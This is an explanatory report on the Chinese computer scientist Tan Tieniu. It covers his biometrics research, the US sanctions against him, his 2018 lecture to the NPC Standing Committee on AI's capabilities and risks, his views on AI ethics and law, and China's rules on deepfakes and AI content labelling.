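# Tan Tieniu on AI ethics and legislation

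## Tan Tieniu's career and how scientists advise China's legislature

Tan Tieniu (谭铁牛, born 1963) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on pattern recognition, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) concerned with finding regularities in images, sound and other data. He holds China's highest scientific title, academician (elected member) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS). He has also held senior political posts, first in Hong Kong and then at Nanjing University. In 2018 he lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature. The full NPC meets once a year, in March; the smaller Standing Committee legislates the rest of the time and sets the legislative agenda. Since March 2026 Tan has chaired the World Data Organization, a new international body based in Beijing.

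Tan has spoken to China's legislators as an outside expert while holding office in the same political system. The weight of such advice depends partly on the channel, because recipients have very different duties when they receive a lecture, a bill or a suggestion.

### Career

Tan comes from Chaling County in Hunan Province. He joined the Chinese Communist Party in 1983 and finished his first degree at Xi'an Jiaotong University in 1984. He earned a master's degree (1986) and a doctorate (1989) at Imperial College London, according to *Reflections and Outlook on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Moscow State University's notice for a lecture he gave there that October. He then worked at the University of Reading until 1998, when he returned to China to join the CAS Institute of Automation in Beijing.

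He became the institute's director-general and also directed its National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition. He then served the academy as deputy secretary-general and, from 2013, as a vice president. Moscow State University credits him with more than 600 papers, more than 100 patents and the King-Sun Fu Prize, the highest award of the International Association for Pattern Recognition. He is also an International Fellow of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering.

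At the end of 2016 he left research management for Hong Kong, as a deputy director of the Liaison Office, which represents the central government in the city. The post carries the rank of vice minister. In September 2022 he became Party secretary of Nanjing University, meaning head of its Communist Party committee, which in a Chinese university is the senior post alongside the president. He left in March 2026, the month in which he took over the World Data Organization. (The academy's own notice, Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS Member TAN Tieniu Elected as the First Chairman of the Council* (2026), dates from 30 April and still has the Nanjing title beside his name. Most likely it describes him as he stood on the day of the election, 30 March.)

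### Biometrics and surveillance research

Much of Tan's research is on biometrics, which means identifying people by bodily traits such as the iris, face or gait. Iris recognition is the easiest of these methods to follow from start to finish.

The iris is the coloured ring around the pupil. Its fine texture differs from person to person, and even between one person's two eyes, and it changes little in adult life. John Daugman, a computer scientist at Cambridge, published the standard method for identifying people by this texture in 1993. A camera takes a close-up in near-infrared light, which brings out the texture even in dark eyes. Software finds where the iris meets the pupil and where it meets the white of the eye. It then unrolls the ring into a rectangle of fixed size, so that images can be compared even if the pupil was wider in one than in the other.

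Next, the software converts the rectangle into a string of ones and zeros called the iris code. Daugman did this with wavelet filters, which respond to light and dark stripes of a given width. In 2009, Tan and his colleague Zhenan Sun published another method, based on what they called ordinal measures, that is simple enough to do by hand. The software compares the average brightness of two nearby patches of the iris and writes 1 if the first is brighter, otherwise 0. It repeats this at many positions to build the code. Only the order matters, so a moderate change in lighting leaves most of the code intact. For example, if two patches average 112 and 97, the bit is 1, and it is still 1 if they average 84 and 73 in a dimmer photograph of the same eye.

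Comparing two eyes then comes down to counting disagreements. Take two very short codes, 10110010 and 10010110. They differ in the third and sixth positions. Say an eyelash covers the last position in one of the photographs, so the software throws that position out and seven remain. The distance between the codes is 2/7, or about 0.29. The general formula, a version of what engineers call the Hamming distance, is

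$$d = \frac{\text{usable positions where the two codes differ}}{\text{positions usable in both images}}$$

People tilt their heads, so the software also slides one code a few steps left and right against the other and keeps the smallest distance it finds.

Seven bits are too few to identify anyone. If each bit were a coin toss, two unrelated eyes would match this closely or better about 23% of the time. Daugman's codes have 2,048 bits. Neighbouring bits are correlated, so a code behaves more like 250 independent coin tosses, but that is still enough to tell eyes apart. Unrelated eyes differ in very nearly half their bits, and they differ in less than a third of them less than once in a million comparisons. Two photographs of the same eye usually differ in well under a third.

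All of this depends on a person standing close to the camera and holding still. Surveillance cameras record people at a distance, from odd angles, and often without their knowledge, so researchers in the field also work on recognizing faces and gait. Besides identifying people, video surveillance software has to pick out people and vehicles in the footage, follow them from frame to frame, and raise an alarm when it detects an event on a preset list, such as someone entering a closed area.

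Tan appears to have done much of this work for public security. Secondary accounts of his career list a third prize in Beijing's municipal science awards in 2008, for a real-time video surveillance and early-warning system, a second prize in the National Science and Technology Progress Award in 2011, for software that interprets security footage, and a grant from 2012 to 2016 for "social perception data processing for public security". Official sources confirm less. Moscow State University mentions several national science and technology awards without naming them, and leaves out the grant. That is consistent with the 2011 prize but doesn't support the other two items. All three fit his field, but they are best treated as reported rather than confirmed. His related work on detecting forged images bears more directly on his later views about deepfakes.

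### The US sanctions of 2021

On 16 July 2021 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned seven deputy directors of the Liaison Office by adding them to its list of Specially Designated Nationals. JURIST's *US sanctions seven Chinese officials over Hong Kong democracy crackdowns* (2021) names Tan among them. A listing freezes any property a person has within US reach and bars Americans from doing business with them. OFAC acted under Executive Order 13936, which President Trump had signed in July 2020, two weeks after China imposed a National Security Law on Hong Kong.

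The State Department justified the sanctions by citing the Liaison Office's conduct. Its press release, quoted in the law firm Covington's client alert *U.S. Issues Hong Kong Business Advisory and Hong Kong-Related Sanctions* (2021), called the office Beijing's main platform for projecting influence in Hong Kong and accused it of having "repeatedly undermined" the autonomy promised to the city in the Sino-British Joint Declaration. JURIST reported that Secretary of State Antony Blinken complained about the disqualification of elected lawmakers and the loyalty oaths demanded of officials. These charges concern Hong Kong's politics, not surveillance technology or AI, so it would be a mistake to read the sanctions as a judgement on Tan's research.

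A second US measure followed on 20 December 2021, when the State Department identified five deputy directors of the Liaison Office under the Hong Kong Autonomy Act. The 2020 statute requires the department to identify foreigners who have contributed to China's failure to meet its obligations to Hong Kong, and it threatens penalties for foreign banks that knowingly carry out significant transactions with them. In *Hong Kong Autonomy Act Report to Congress*, the department's spokesman, Price (2021), described the five as officials "whose actions have reduced Hong Kong's autonomy", but he did not name them or say what any of them had done. As of 1 February 2022, the US Treasury had found no foreign bank making such a transaction, according to its *Report Pursuant to Section 5(b) of the Hong Kong Autonomy Act*.

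The day after the July sanctions, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called them illegal, "nothing more than a waste of paper", and an interference in domestic affairs, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on US Issuance* (2021). The spokesperson argued that the security law had restored stability and that residents still enjoyed their rights. On 23 July, the ministry announced countersanctions under China's new Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law against six people and one organisation, the Hong Kong Democratic Council, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Decision to Impose Sanctions* (2021). The best-known targets were Wilbur Ross, a former US commerce secretary, and Sophie Richardson, China director at Human Rights Watch.

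Tan's legal position changed again in July 2026, when the national emergency behind the executive order expired, ending the basis for the original listing. OFAC's *Hong Kong-related Designations Updates and Removals* (2026), dated 17 July, removed two of the seven deputy directors, Qiu Hong and Yang Jianping, from the sanctions list. Tan and the other four were moved to a different list under the Autonomy Act, so they are almost certainly the five whom the State Department had reported in December 2021. The change has little practical effect on Tan, who leads an international organisation while under US sanctions. His property remains blocked, and the Act still prohibits transactions with him, apart from the import of goods.

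### Three routes to the legislature

A scientist who wants to influence Chinese legislation has three main ways to reach the NPC, and only one is open to someone without a seat.

One way scientists advise the legislature is by invited lecture. The Standing Committee asks specialists to lecture its members, usually around its regular sessions, and Tan gave one of these lectures in 2018. Specialists have no right to give one, the speaker puts nothing to a vote, and no one has to reply. But the members decide which laws China drafts next, and they hear the argument at length from the person making it. Any influence comes through persuasion, so it is hard to trace afterwards.

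The other two routes belong to NPC deputies, the members of the legislature. Deputies have a constitutional standing that guest speakers lack. Li Hongzhong (李鸿忠, 2025), a vice-chairman of the Standing Committee, described them as members of the organs of state power when he presented an amendment to the law on deputies.

A deputy bill is a formal submission, nearly always a request to make or change a law. Only a whole delegation (deputies sit in delegations, mostly by province) or a group of at least 30 deputies can file one. Changhao (2025) describes how the NPC handles these bills in *February 2025*, an issue of the NPC Observer newsletter. After the March session closes, the bills go to the NPC's special committees, each of which covers a policy area. The committees consult the relevant ministries and report their recommendations on each bill to the Standing Committee at the end of the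 year. In 2024 deputies filed 298 bills, and all but four proposed legislation.

The committees have to consider a bill but don't have to agree with it, and the outcomes for 2024 varied a lot. Si Fuchun and other deputies asked for a law on computer chips. The government's planning agency thought the need for one required more study, the committee agreed, and the idea went no further for the time being. Fang Yan and others asked for an AI law, with an emphasis on protecting state secrets and preventing espionage that uses AI. They got a more favorable answer, which was that the Ministry of Science and Technology was already leading work on such a law and had a "framework draft". But AI legislation was on the Standing Committee's plans before the committee answered them. The same is true of most of the bills that Changhao reports as making progress, including those for a law to promote the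 digital economy. Such bills seem mainly to push along projects already under way, and also to get ministries to report their progress. So a law that follows a deputy's bill is weak evidence that the bill caused it.

The third route, the deputy suggestion, is less formal and far more common. A single deputy can file one on nearly any subject, and the responsible government body must answer it, normally within three months, or six for difficult matters. The rules guarantee only a reply. By noon on 10 March 2024, for example, the delegation from Jiangsu, the province of which Nanjing is the capital, had filed 11 bills and 466 suggestions, according to the Nanjing newspaper *Modern Express* (现代快报). Replies can be substantial. Li Hongbin, a physics teacher and deputy head of a Nanjing school, told the same newspaper in 2025 that his suggestion on excessive pressure in schools had brought a phone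 call from the education ministry and a seven-page reply that several national bodies had worked out together.

Proposals also reach the government through the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets at the same time as the NPC each March and passes no laws. Zhou Zhihua, an AI researcher, is a vice president of Nanjing University and, like Tan, a CAS academician. In 2025 he called for faster legislation on AI-generated content as a member of the Consultative Conference, *Modern Express* (现代快报) reported in 2026. A loose reference to a proposal on AI law by "a Nanjing University academician" may well be to Zhou rather than Tan.

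### Was Tan an NPC deputy?

No official list of deputies found so far confirms that Tan has held a seat in the National People's Congress (NPC), so the congress and delegation he may have served in cannot be identified. Secondary accounts list him as a delegate to four Communist Party congresses, the 16th to the 19th, held between 2002 and 2017. Those congresses choose the Party's leadership but do not legislate, and attending them does not give delegates the right to file bills in the NPC.

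The 2023 biography from Moscow State University does not mention an NPC seat. This is only weak evidence that Tan never held one, because the biography was written for an academic audience and omits most of his political record other than full-time posts, including his four Party congresses. He may have been a deputy at some point.

If Tan sat with the Jiangsu delegation while he ran Nanjing University, the 2024 figures slightly narrow what he could have proposed. The delegation requested five new laws that year, on settling social disputes, farmland quality, the Huai River, low-altitude aviation and volunteering. Its other six bills sought changes to existing laws, including those on bankruptcy, labour and renewable energy. 现代快报 lists no bill on AI. The newspaper describes the 466 suggestions only by theme, and 75 of them fell under a heading that covered science and technology. One of those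 could have been his, but no known source attributes any of them to him.

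## What he told legislators AI can and cannot do

Tan lectured the NPC Standing Committee on 26 October 2018, in a study session after one of its regular meetings, according to *NPC STANDING COMMITTEE HAS STUDY SESSION ON AI*, a short report from the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, an Indian think tank. It was the seventh special lecture to the 13th NPC's Standing Committee, which had taken office that March. A month later, DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, published the full text in English as Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. The heading lists only his scientific posts, though by then he had worked at the Liaison Office in Hong Kong for nearly two years.

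Tan began by describing two camps. The "angel camp" expects a fourth industrial revolution that will improve factories, transport, schools and hospitals. The "devil camp" thinks AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and could set off a third world war. Tan joined neither camp, though he took the risks seriously enough to cite *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by 14 institutions including Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI. He thought that many people, hopeful or frightened, overestimated what AI could already do. Some believed it had reached the level of a five-year-old child, and others that robots would rule the world within 30 years. He spent much of the lecture arguing for lower expectations, starting from history.

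### Booms, downturns and their lessons

Tan divided the history of AI into six periods. The field got its name at a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, and early successes followed, including programs that proved theorems and played checkers. Researchers then tried much harder problems and failed, so the field entered a slump that lasted until the early 1970s. One failure he mentioned was that machines could not prove that the sum of two continuous functions is continuous.

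The proof is short. A function f is continuous at a point a if you can keep f(x) as close as you like to f(a) by keeping x close enough to a. To hold the sum of f and g within a small distance ε, hold each function within ε/2:

$$|(f(x)+g(x))-(f(a)+g(a))| \le |f(x)-f(a)|+|g(x)-g(a)| < \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

Mathematics students learn this early in a first course on analysis.

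A second boom, from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, came with expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying stored knowledge of one field, such as medicine or geology. As people tried to use them more widely, they found that the programs lacked common sense, reasoned too simply and were hard to supply with knowledge. About ten years of decline followed. Steady growth resumed in the mid-1990s, helped by the internet. Another boom began in 2011 and was still under way when Tan spoke. He credited it to deep neural networks, plentiful data and faster chips.

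Tan drew six lessons from this history. Major breakthroughs in AI are hard when any one of theory, data, computing power or practical uses is missing. Basic research sustains a field, demand from users drives innovation, and ideas from other disciplines offer a shortcut to breakthroughs. He said that funders should tolerate failure, and that planners should set goals that suit the current state of science and the economy, because unrealistic goals had caused several of the downturns.

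That last lesson matters most for Tan's advice, and it fits the first downturn better than the second. Expert systems disappointed people partly because expectations were too high, but the programs also had technical flaws that more modest plans would not have fixed. The lesson also conflicts somewhat with Tan's own example of good basic research, Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks for 30 years before they transformed the field. For much of that time, most AI researchers thought the approach unpromising, and a planner in 1995 who funded only realistic goals might well have turned Hinton down. Tan could reply that funders should tolerate failure, but he did not explain how to tell an unrealistic goal from a neglected one.

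### Specialised and general AI

Tan distinguished specialised AI, built for one well-defined task, from general AI, which can handle many kinds of problem as the human brain does. He thought specialised AI had succeeded because its tasks have clear requirements and limits, and because engineers can model them fairly simply. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the human champion at Go. Speech recognition had an error rate of 5.1%, about the same as a professional stenographer's, and other systems diagnosed skin cancer as well as doctors.

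Tan said general AI was "still in its starting phase". People can apply what they learn from one case to others, and they use the same brain to see, reason, plan and design. To show how far AI had progressed, he borrowed a scheme from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the first stage, people write the rules that a machine follows. In the second, machines learn statistical patterns from data, and in the third they adapt to context on their own. He put the AI of 2018 in the second stage. It had made great progress in perception and learning but was very weak at abstraction and reasoning.

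He summed this up by saying that AI had intelligence but not wisdom, IQ but not emotional intelligence, and special talents but not all-round genius. He also said it could "compute" but not "calculate". This is almost certainly a pun in Chinese, where 计算 means computing and the same characters reversed, 算计, mean scheming.

Tan treated "general" and "strong" AI as the same thing. His colleague at Nanjing University, Zhou Zhihua, distinguishes them and uses "strong AI" to mean AI with a consciousness of its own, according to a digest of talks at a conference for university teachers (江苏省高等教育学会、南京理工大学, *2026年高校人工智能通识教育高质量发展论坛暨师资能力提升研修班会议内容摘编*, 2026). By Zhou's definition, a machine could outperform people at every task and still not be strong AI. Tan's definition concerns what systems can do, so their performance can prove him wrong.

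### China's weaknesses and his advice

Tan called China's AI development "top-heavy", meaning that it was strong on the surface but weak in its foundations. China had strong government support, a huge market and plenty of data. It published more AI papers than any other country, and since 2012 it had produced more new AI patents than the United States. Its companies were among the world leaders in applications such as face and speech recognition. Tan hoped that an "intelligence dividend" would make up for China's shrinking supply of workers. But China ranked only 34th for the citation impact of its AI papers, and no Chinese company made the top ten in a ranking of more than 100 makers of AI chips.

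The comparisons he gave with the United States varied a lot:

| Measure | China | United States | US figure as a multiple of China's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI companies | 1,040 | 2,039 | 2.0 |
| AI professionals, by LinkedIn's count | over 50,000 | over 850,000 | about 17 |
| High-quality papers on frontier topics | 248 | 1,325 | 5.3 |
| Authors in the same survey | 2,267 | 4,804 | 2.1 |

The LinkedIn figure is the outlier, probably because LinkedIn counts its own members and relatively few Chinese professionals used it. The last two rows depend on the keywords that Tan and his colleagues chose for their search, such as "deep learning" and "brain-like intelligence". If both counts cover the same research, American authors each produced about two and a half times as many high-quality papers as Chinese authors, and a shortage of researchers was not China's only problem.

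Tan's recommendations mostly follow from these weaknesses. He wanted a national centre for basic AI research that would work closely with neuroscience and psychology, because China was strong in applications but weak in theory. He wanted AI teaching to start in primary school, with proper textbooks, equipment and trained teachers, because China lacked skilled people. He also complained that Chinese universities and companies worked separately and shared too little data. He wanted the state to bring them and the military together, as he believed the United States had done.

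Tan based his argument for home-grown core technology on what had recently happened to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer. In April 2018 the United States banned American companies from selling to ZTE, which soon had to stop its main operations for lack of American parts. Tan warned that Chinese AI could be cut off in the same way, since American companies led in chips, operating systems and the open-source software that developers build on. He advised China to develop its own, and then to export cheap AI products to Asia, Africa and South America. The last two of his eight recommendations were for better AI laws and more research into AI's social effects.

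Tan first advised legislators to be patient. AlphaGo's victory over the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had convinced much of the public that AI could do anything. Local governments, companies and venture funds then rushed into the field, and some people exaggerated their AI work to make money. Tan expected this kind of rush to end as quickly as it had begun. He thought that general AI still needed years of research and that industry, transport and medicine would change slowly, so nobody should develop AI for short-term profit.

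This call for patience is the only part of his advice that depends much on what AI can do. The rest depends on China's position. For example, a chip embargo hurts a country that imports chips however well AI reasons.

### How his account of AI has aged

Tan's remark about weak reasoning was fair in 2018 but is now out of date. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, enough for a gold medal. These problems are much harder than proving that the sum of two continuous functions is continuous, which AI once failed to do. The contest sets new problems every year and requires full written proofs, so contestants can't get far on memory alone.

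AI systems have also improved outside mathematics. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. That length was about an hour in March 2025. METR found at the time that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, measured mostly on software tasks, and it has kept growing since.

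The line between specialised and general AI has blurred as well. AlphaGo could not diagnose skin cancer, but a single language model can now write software, prove theorems and translate. So general AI is well past its starting phase, even if people disagree about whether it has arrived. Chinese researchers also disagree about whether to aim for it. *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*, an article in a Chinese computing journal, argues for developing general systems in data centres alongside specialised AI, with trustworthy and usable AI as the main goal. The case for specialised AI was different in 2018, when it was the only kind that worked well.

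Tan was partly right about how AI would improve. He named algorithms, computing power and data as the three essentials, and AI companies built today's language models by using vastly more of all three. He also complained that deep learning needed people to label huge numbers of training examples, and he expected systems that could learn with less help. Language models do much of their learning without labels, by predicting the next word in ordinary text.

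But he also looked to brain science and to new theories to succeed deep learning, while the main advances have come from deep learning itself. Some Chinese researchers still share his hope. *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, summarises an interview with the AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu. Zhu wants China to explore several routes at once, including models of human cognition and learning from "small data", instead of following the American focus on large language models.

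### Whether he changed his mind

Tan has not withdrawn his 2018 account in any later statement found so far. In 2019 he wrote about the history, present and future of AI in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. In October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, he gave the lecture in Moscow, but Moscow State University's notice of it included no abstract.

The best evidence comes from a keynote he gave to school principals and education officials while he was Party secretary of Nanjing University. *Tan Tieniu delivers opening keynote at AI training program for school principals*, the university's summary, is undated, but the talk covered large models and humanoid robots, so it came well after 2018. Tan repeated all six of his lessons from history, in the same order and in nearly the same words. He now described specialised AI as maturing and general AI as "a challenging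 goal", which is slightly more hopeful than "still in its starting phase". He also predicted that AI would move from "specialized to multipurpose", where in 2018 he had predicted a move to general AI. This may only be a difference in translation, since the Chinese word 通用 can mean either. The summary doesn't mention weak reasoning, but Tan may have dropped the point or the writer may have left it out.

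His emphasis changed. In 2018 he told legislators that AI was "not omnipotent" and concluded that China should be rational and pragmatic. He told the principals the same thing about AI's limits but concluded that ignoring AI was "simply not an option". He began a lecture to more than a thousand students and teachers with a similar line, according to Nanjing University's *NJU Launches 5th Graduate Academic and Technology Festival on Pukou Campus*. The audience may explain some of this change, since the legislators could feed a bubble, while the teachers and students he spoke to later might need encouragement.

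Tan was still lecturing officials on AI in August 2026, when he spoke to the minister of water resources and his deputies. He reviewed 70 years of AI and discussed its use in preventing disasters, according to Chinese Academy of Sciences' *TAN Tieniu Delivers Academic Lecture at Ministry of Water Resources* (2026). The notice has no detail on what he thinks AI can now do. (It also still gives his Nanjing title, five months after he left, so the academy may just be slow to update its titles.)

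### Which advice still holds

His advice on core technology has held up best. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, which is close to what he had warned about. The advice matters more now that AI is more capable, because losing access to chips does a country more harm.

The case for basic research also still holds, though it is harder to judge how far China has closed the gap. Leading figures in Chinese AI put the chance of China taking the lead at no more than 20%, according to Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), a financial news report on a summit that included Alibaba, Tencent and the developer of the Kimi models. The figure is a rough guess from a thin source, but the people who gave it have little reason to understate China's chances.

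China has caught up in one important part of open-source AI, the size of its models. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Chen and Gu (2026) call it the world's largest open-source model by that measure in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times. A larger model isn't necessarily more capable. Tan's complaint in 2018 was also partly about the tools for building models, such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, and a large Chinese model does not show that China has replaced them.

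Tan later acted on his own advice about education. In September 2024 Nanjing University launched an AI course for all its new undergraduates, and he gave the first lecture to more than 4,000 of them, as Wang and Zhang (2024) report in *NJU launches Artificial Intelligence General Education Core Courses*. Such general teaching looks at least as useful now as it did in 2018. It is less clear how many more specialists China needs, since AI can do a growing share of their work.

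His call for patience has held up worst. It combined two predictions, that general AI would take a long time and that AI would change traditional industries slowly, and they turned out differently. A planner who relied on the first would have been late to invest in language models, though Tan was mainly criticizing speculators and copycat local projects, and he did want China to research general AI. The second doesn't depend on how well AI reasons, because hospitals and factories need time to retrain staff, replace equipment and work out who is responsible for mistakes.

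## His positions on AI law, ethics and deepfakes, and the rules China has made

In his 2018 lecture, Tan named five harms that better AI laws might address. He did not define them, but his examples suggest roughly what he meant:

- Loss of control over security (安全失控): people can no longer keep AI systems, or those who misuse them, in check. The report on malicious uses of AI that he cited covers threats to computers, to physical safety and to politics.
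- Loss of legal precision (法律失准): existing law stops giving clear answers. For example, who owns the rights to something an AI system creates, and which traffic rules apply to a car without a driver?
- Loss of moral standards (道德失范): people use AI in ways that most others would condemn. Discrimination and bias probably belong here.
- Loss of ethical order (伦理失常): AI upsets the accepted relationship between people and machines. Tan mentioned devices that connect brains to computers.
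- Loss of privacy (隐私失密): personal information leaks or falls into the wrong hands.

His most detailed example was the legal status of robots. In 2016 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", which could be liable for damage they caused. The full Parliament asked the European Commission in 2017 to consider the idea, but the Commission never proposed it. Tan also cited Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement that it was giving citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, though that was mostly a publicity stunt. He asked whether AI systems should become legal subjects but did not answer the question.

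Tan asked legislators for more research on AI legislation, then laws and regulations, and a "robust, open, and transparent" system of supervision. He wanted studies of AI's effects on national security, social governance, jobs, ethics and privacy, with countermeasures prepared in advance. He also asked for security testing, technical standards, and a regular channel between scientists and ethicists. He didn't ask for a single general AI law, propose penalties or set a deadline, and he didn't mention deepfakes. His main argument for legislation was that China's slowness in making rules could hold back its AI industry.

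Five days after the lecture, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session to strengthen research on AI's legal, ethical and social problems. The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 had already called for this research and for a framework of laws and ethics, in nearly the same words, so the timing doesn't show that Tan influenced him. *Analysis and Strategy of AI Ethical Problems*, a 2021 paper by Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan, quotes both passages.

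### The 2021 ethics paper

This paper is the fullest statement of Tan's views on AI ethics, although he wrote it with a fellow computer scientist and a law scholar at Renmin University. As corresponding author, he was responsible for answering for the paper after publication. It appeared in the academy's *Bulletin* that November, while he was still working in Hong Kong.

The paper concludes that AI is a tool and not a legal subject, which answers the question he had left open. It starts from the philosopher James Moor's four kinds of ethical agent. Some machines merely have ethical effects, and others have safety built in by their designers. A third kind can apply ethical rules to new situations, and a full ethical agent has free will, as a person does. The paper argues that legal responsibility depends on free will and not on how humanlike a machine's behaviour is. AI lacks free will, so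 responsibility stays with people.

This argument is weaker than its conclusion. Companies have no free will either, yet the law treats them as persons so that they can own property and be sued. A better reason to reject electronic persons is that a manufacturer could shift the blame to a robot with no money.

The authors list ten risks, including biased and unexplained decisions, price-fixing by algorithms, mass unemployment and AI weapons. Their example of a threat to life is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They blame a decision to make the car ignore obstacles that looked like leaves or plastic bags, so that passengers would be more comfortable. But US investigators concluded in 2019 that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her, and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing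 outside a crosswalk. The case still supports the authors' point that design choices can cause deaths even when every sensor works.

The authors list deepfakes, automated fake news and targeted propaganda as a risk to public information. They warn that convincing falsehoods could manipulate markets and elections, but they propose no remedy specific to deepfakes.

They endorse China's official policy of "inclusive and prudent" supervision, under which regulators should give new technology room to develop while protecting safety and existing legal rights. Because legislation lags behind the technology, they would begin with soft law, meaning ethics codes and similar guidance that courts do not enforce. They also want ethics committees in research institutes and companies. They call for enforcing the new laws on data security and personal information and for legislating on self-driving cars.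 Before further laws are written, they want a study of whether algorithms need audits or certification.

In 2018 Tan stressed the risk of legislating too slowly, but the 2021 paper gives more weight to the risk of legislating before anyone knows what works. China passed two major data laws in between, so he may have thought the most urgent work was done.

### Proposals by others

Tan is not known to have made any proposal to the NPC on AI law, ethics or deepfakes from 2023 to 2026, or to have given an interview on these subjects at its annual sessions in those years. Several other people did make such proposals.

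Zhou Zhihua called for a law on AI-generated content at the Consultative Conference in March 2025. Labels began to appear on AI-made videos and images soon afterwards, but Zhou told 现代快报 that this was not necessarily his doing and credited a joint effort. His modesty was justified, because China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had already published a draft of the labelling rules in September 2024.

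Li Dongsheng, an NPC deputy who chairs the electronics company TCL, asked at the same session for labelling rules to combat deepfake fraud, as Wang (2025) reported in *TCL, Midea Executives Propose Stricter AI Rules to Combat Deepfakes*. The final rules came out within days of the session, too soon for either man's proposal to have shaped them much.

### How face generators and forgery detectors work

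Tan has co-authored research related to deepfakes, both on generating faces and on detecting forged images. In July 2018, three months before his lecture, he and four colleagues led by Huaibo Huang released IntroVAE, a system that produces photographs of people who do not exist.

IntroVAE has two neural networks. The encoder compresses a photograph into a code, which is a list of numbers, each with a mean and a spread. The generator turns a code back into a picture. During training, the encoder learns to make the codes of real faces look like random draws from a standard bell curve. Anyone can then draw random numbers from that curve and feed them to the generator to get a new face.

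Earlier systems of this type, called variational autoencoders, tended to produce blurry pictures. Huang's team improved them by making the encoder act as a critic too. For every picture it computes how far the code lies from the bell curve:

$$d=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\right)$$

The encoder learns to give real photographs a small d and generated ones a d of at least some margin m, while the generator learns to produce pictures that get a small d anyway. If the code is a single number with a spread of 1, the formula for d reduces to μ²/2, so a generated face with μ = 1 has a d of 0.5. With a margin of 2, that is 1.5 too low, and training adjusts the encoder until such faces get a d of 2 or more. The generator then changes its pictures to bring d back down. The pictures become sharper as this process repeats. The team reported realistic faces of 1,024 by 1,024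 pixels, comparable to or better than those of the best other systems of the time.

IntroVAE generates new faces rather than putting a real person's face into a video, so it is not in itself a deepfake tool. But the face-swapping programs of that period, like IntroVAE, combined encoders with generators.

Tan's work on detection is older and deals mostly with photographs edited by hand. In 2014 he, Wei Wang and Jing Dong published a method that uses traces of JPEG compression to find altered areas. JPEG saves space by rounding numbers that describe the picture to multiples of a fixed step. Suppose a camera rounds to multiples of 5, and a forger edits the picture and saves it again with a step of 3. The original values 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 become 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24 and 30. The values 3, 12, 18 and 27 never occur. A pasted patch usually has a different compression history and lacks these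 gaps, so the software can estimate which parts of the picture were pasted in. The three researchers also built CASIA, a public collection of real and altered images for testing detectors. Its second version has 7,491 authentic pictures and 5,123 altered ones.

This method doesn't work well on faces made entirely by AI, because there may be no pasted patch to find. Newer detectors are neural networks trained on many real and generated images. They often learn the quirks of particular generators, and then do badly on images from a new generator or images that a social media site has compressed.

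In 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested deepfake detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that had circulated online. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so guessing would score 0.5. Leading open-source detectors scored about 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than they had on older tests. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic experts. Generators have improved since, and in September 2026 two Fudan University researchers still described deepfakes as a growing risk to public information and individual rights, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026).

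### Rules on deepfakes and labels

If detectors are unreliable, it makes sense to mark AI content when someone creates it. China has been moving toward this since 2019, when the government told video and audio platforms to label deepfakes. In 2020 the NPC itself passed a Civil Code that forbids infringing a person's rights to their own likeness by forging it with information technology.

China's main rules on deepfakes are the deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023. They cover text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes made by AI. Companies that offer tools for making such content must check their users' identities. If a tool edits faces or voices, the company must remind users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is being edited. Content that could mislead the public needs a visible label.

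The labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, extend this to AI-generated content in general. They require a label that people can see or hear, and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the company that made the content. Platforms then have to sort what users upload:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the file | The content is AI-generated |
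| No hidden label, but the user declares AI use | It may be AI-generated |
| No label or declaration, but other signs of AI | It is suspected to be AI-generated |

The last row raises the problem of detection again. A fraudster can run a freely available model on his own computer, leave out both labels and not disclose that the content is AI-generated. The measures forbid the malicious removal of labels, but that mostly deters people whom the police can find. Labels therefore help more against casual confusion than against the fraud that worried Li Dongsheng. The measures also let a company supply content without a visible label if the user requests it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the company keeps records for at least six months.

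### Ethics review and other gaps that Tan named

China has adopted something close to the ethics committees that Tan and his co-authors wanted. Under review measures in force since December 2023, institutions that do ethically sensitive AI research must set up a committee to examine it. A few kinds of projects, including algorithms that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make safety-critical decisions, need a second review by outside experts. The government issued ethics review measures specifically for AI in April 2026.

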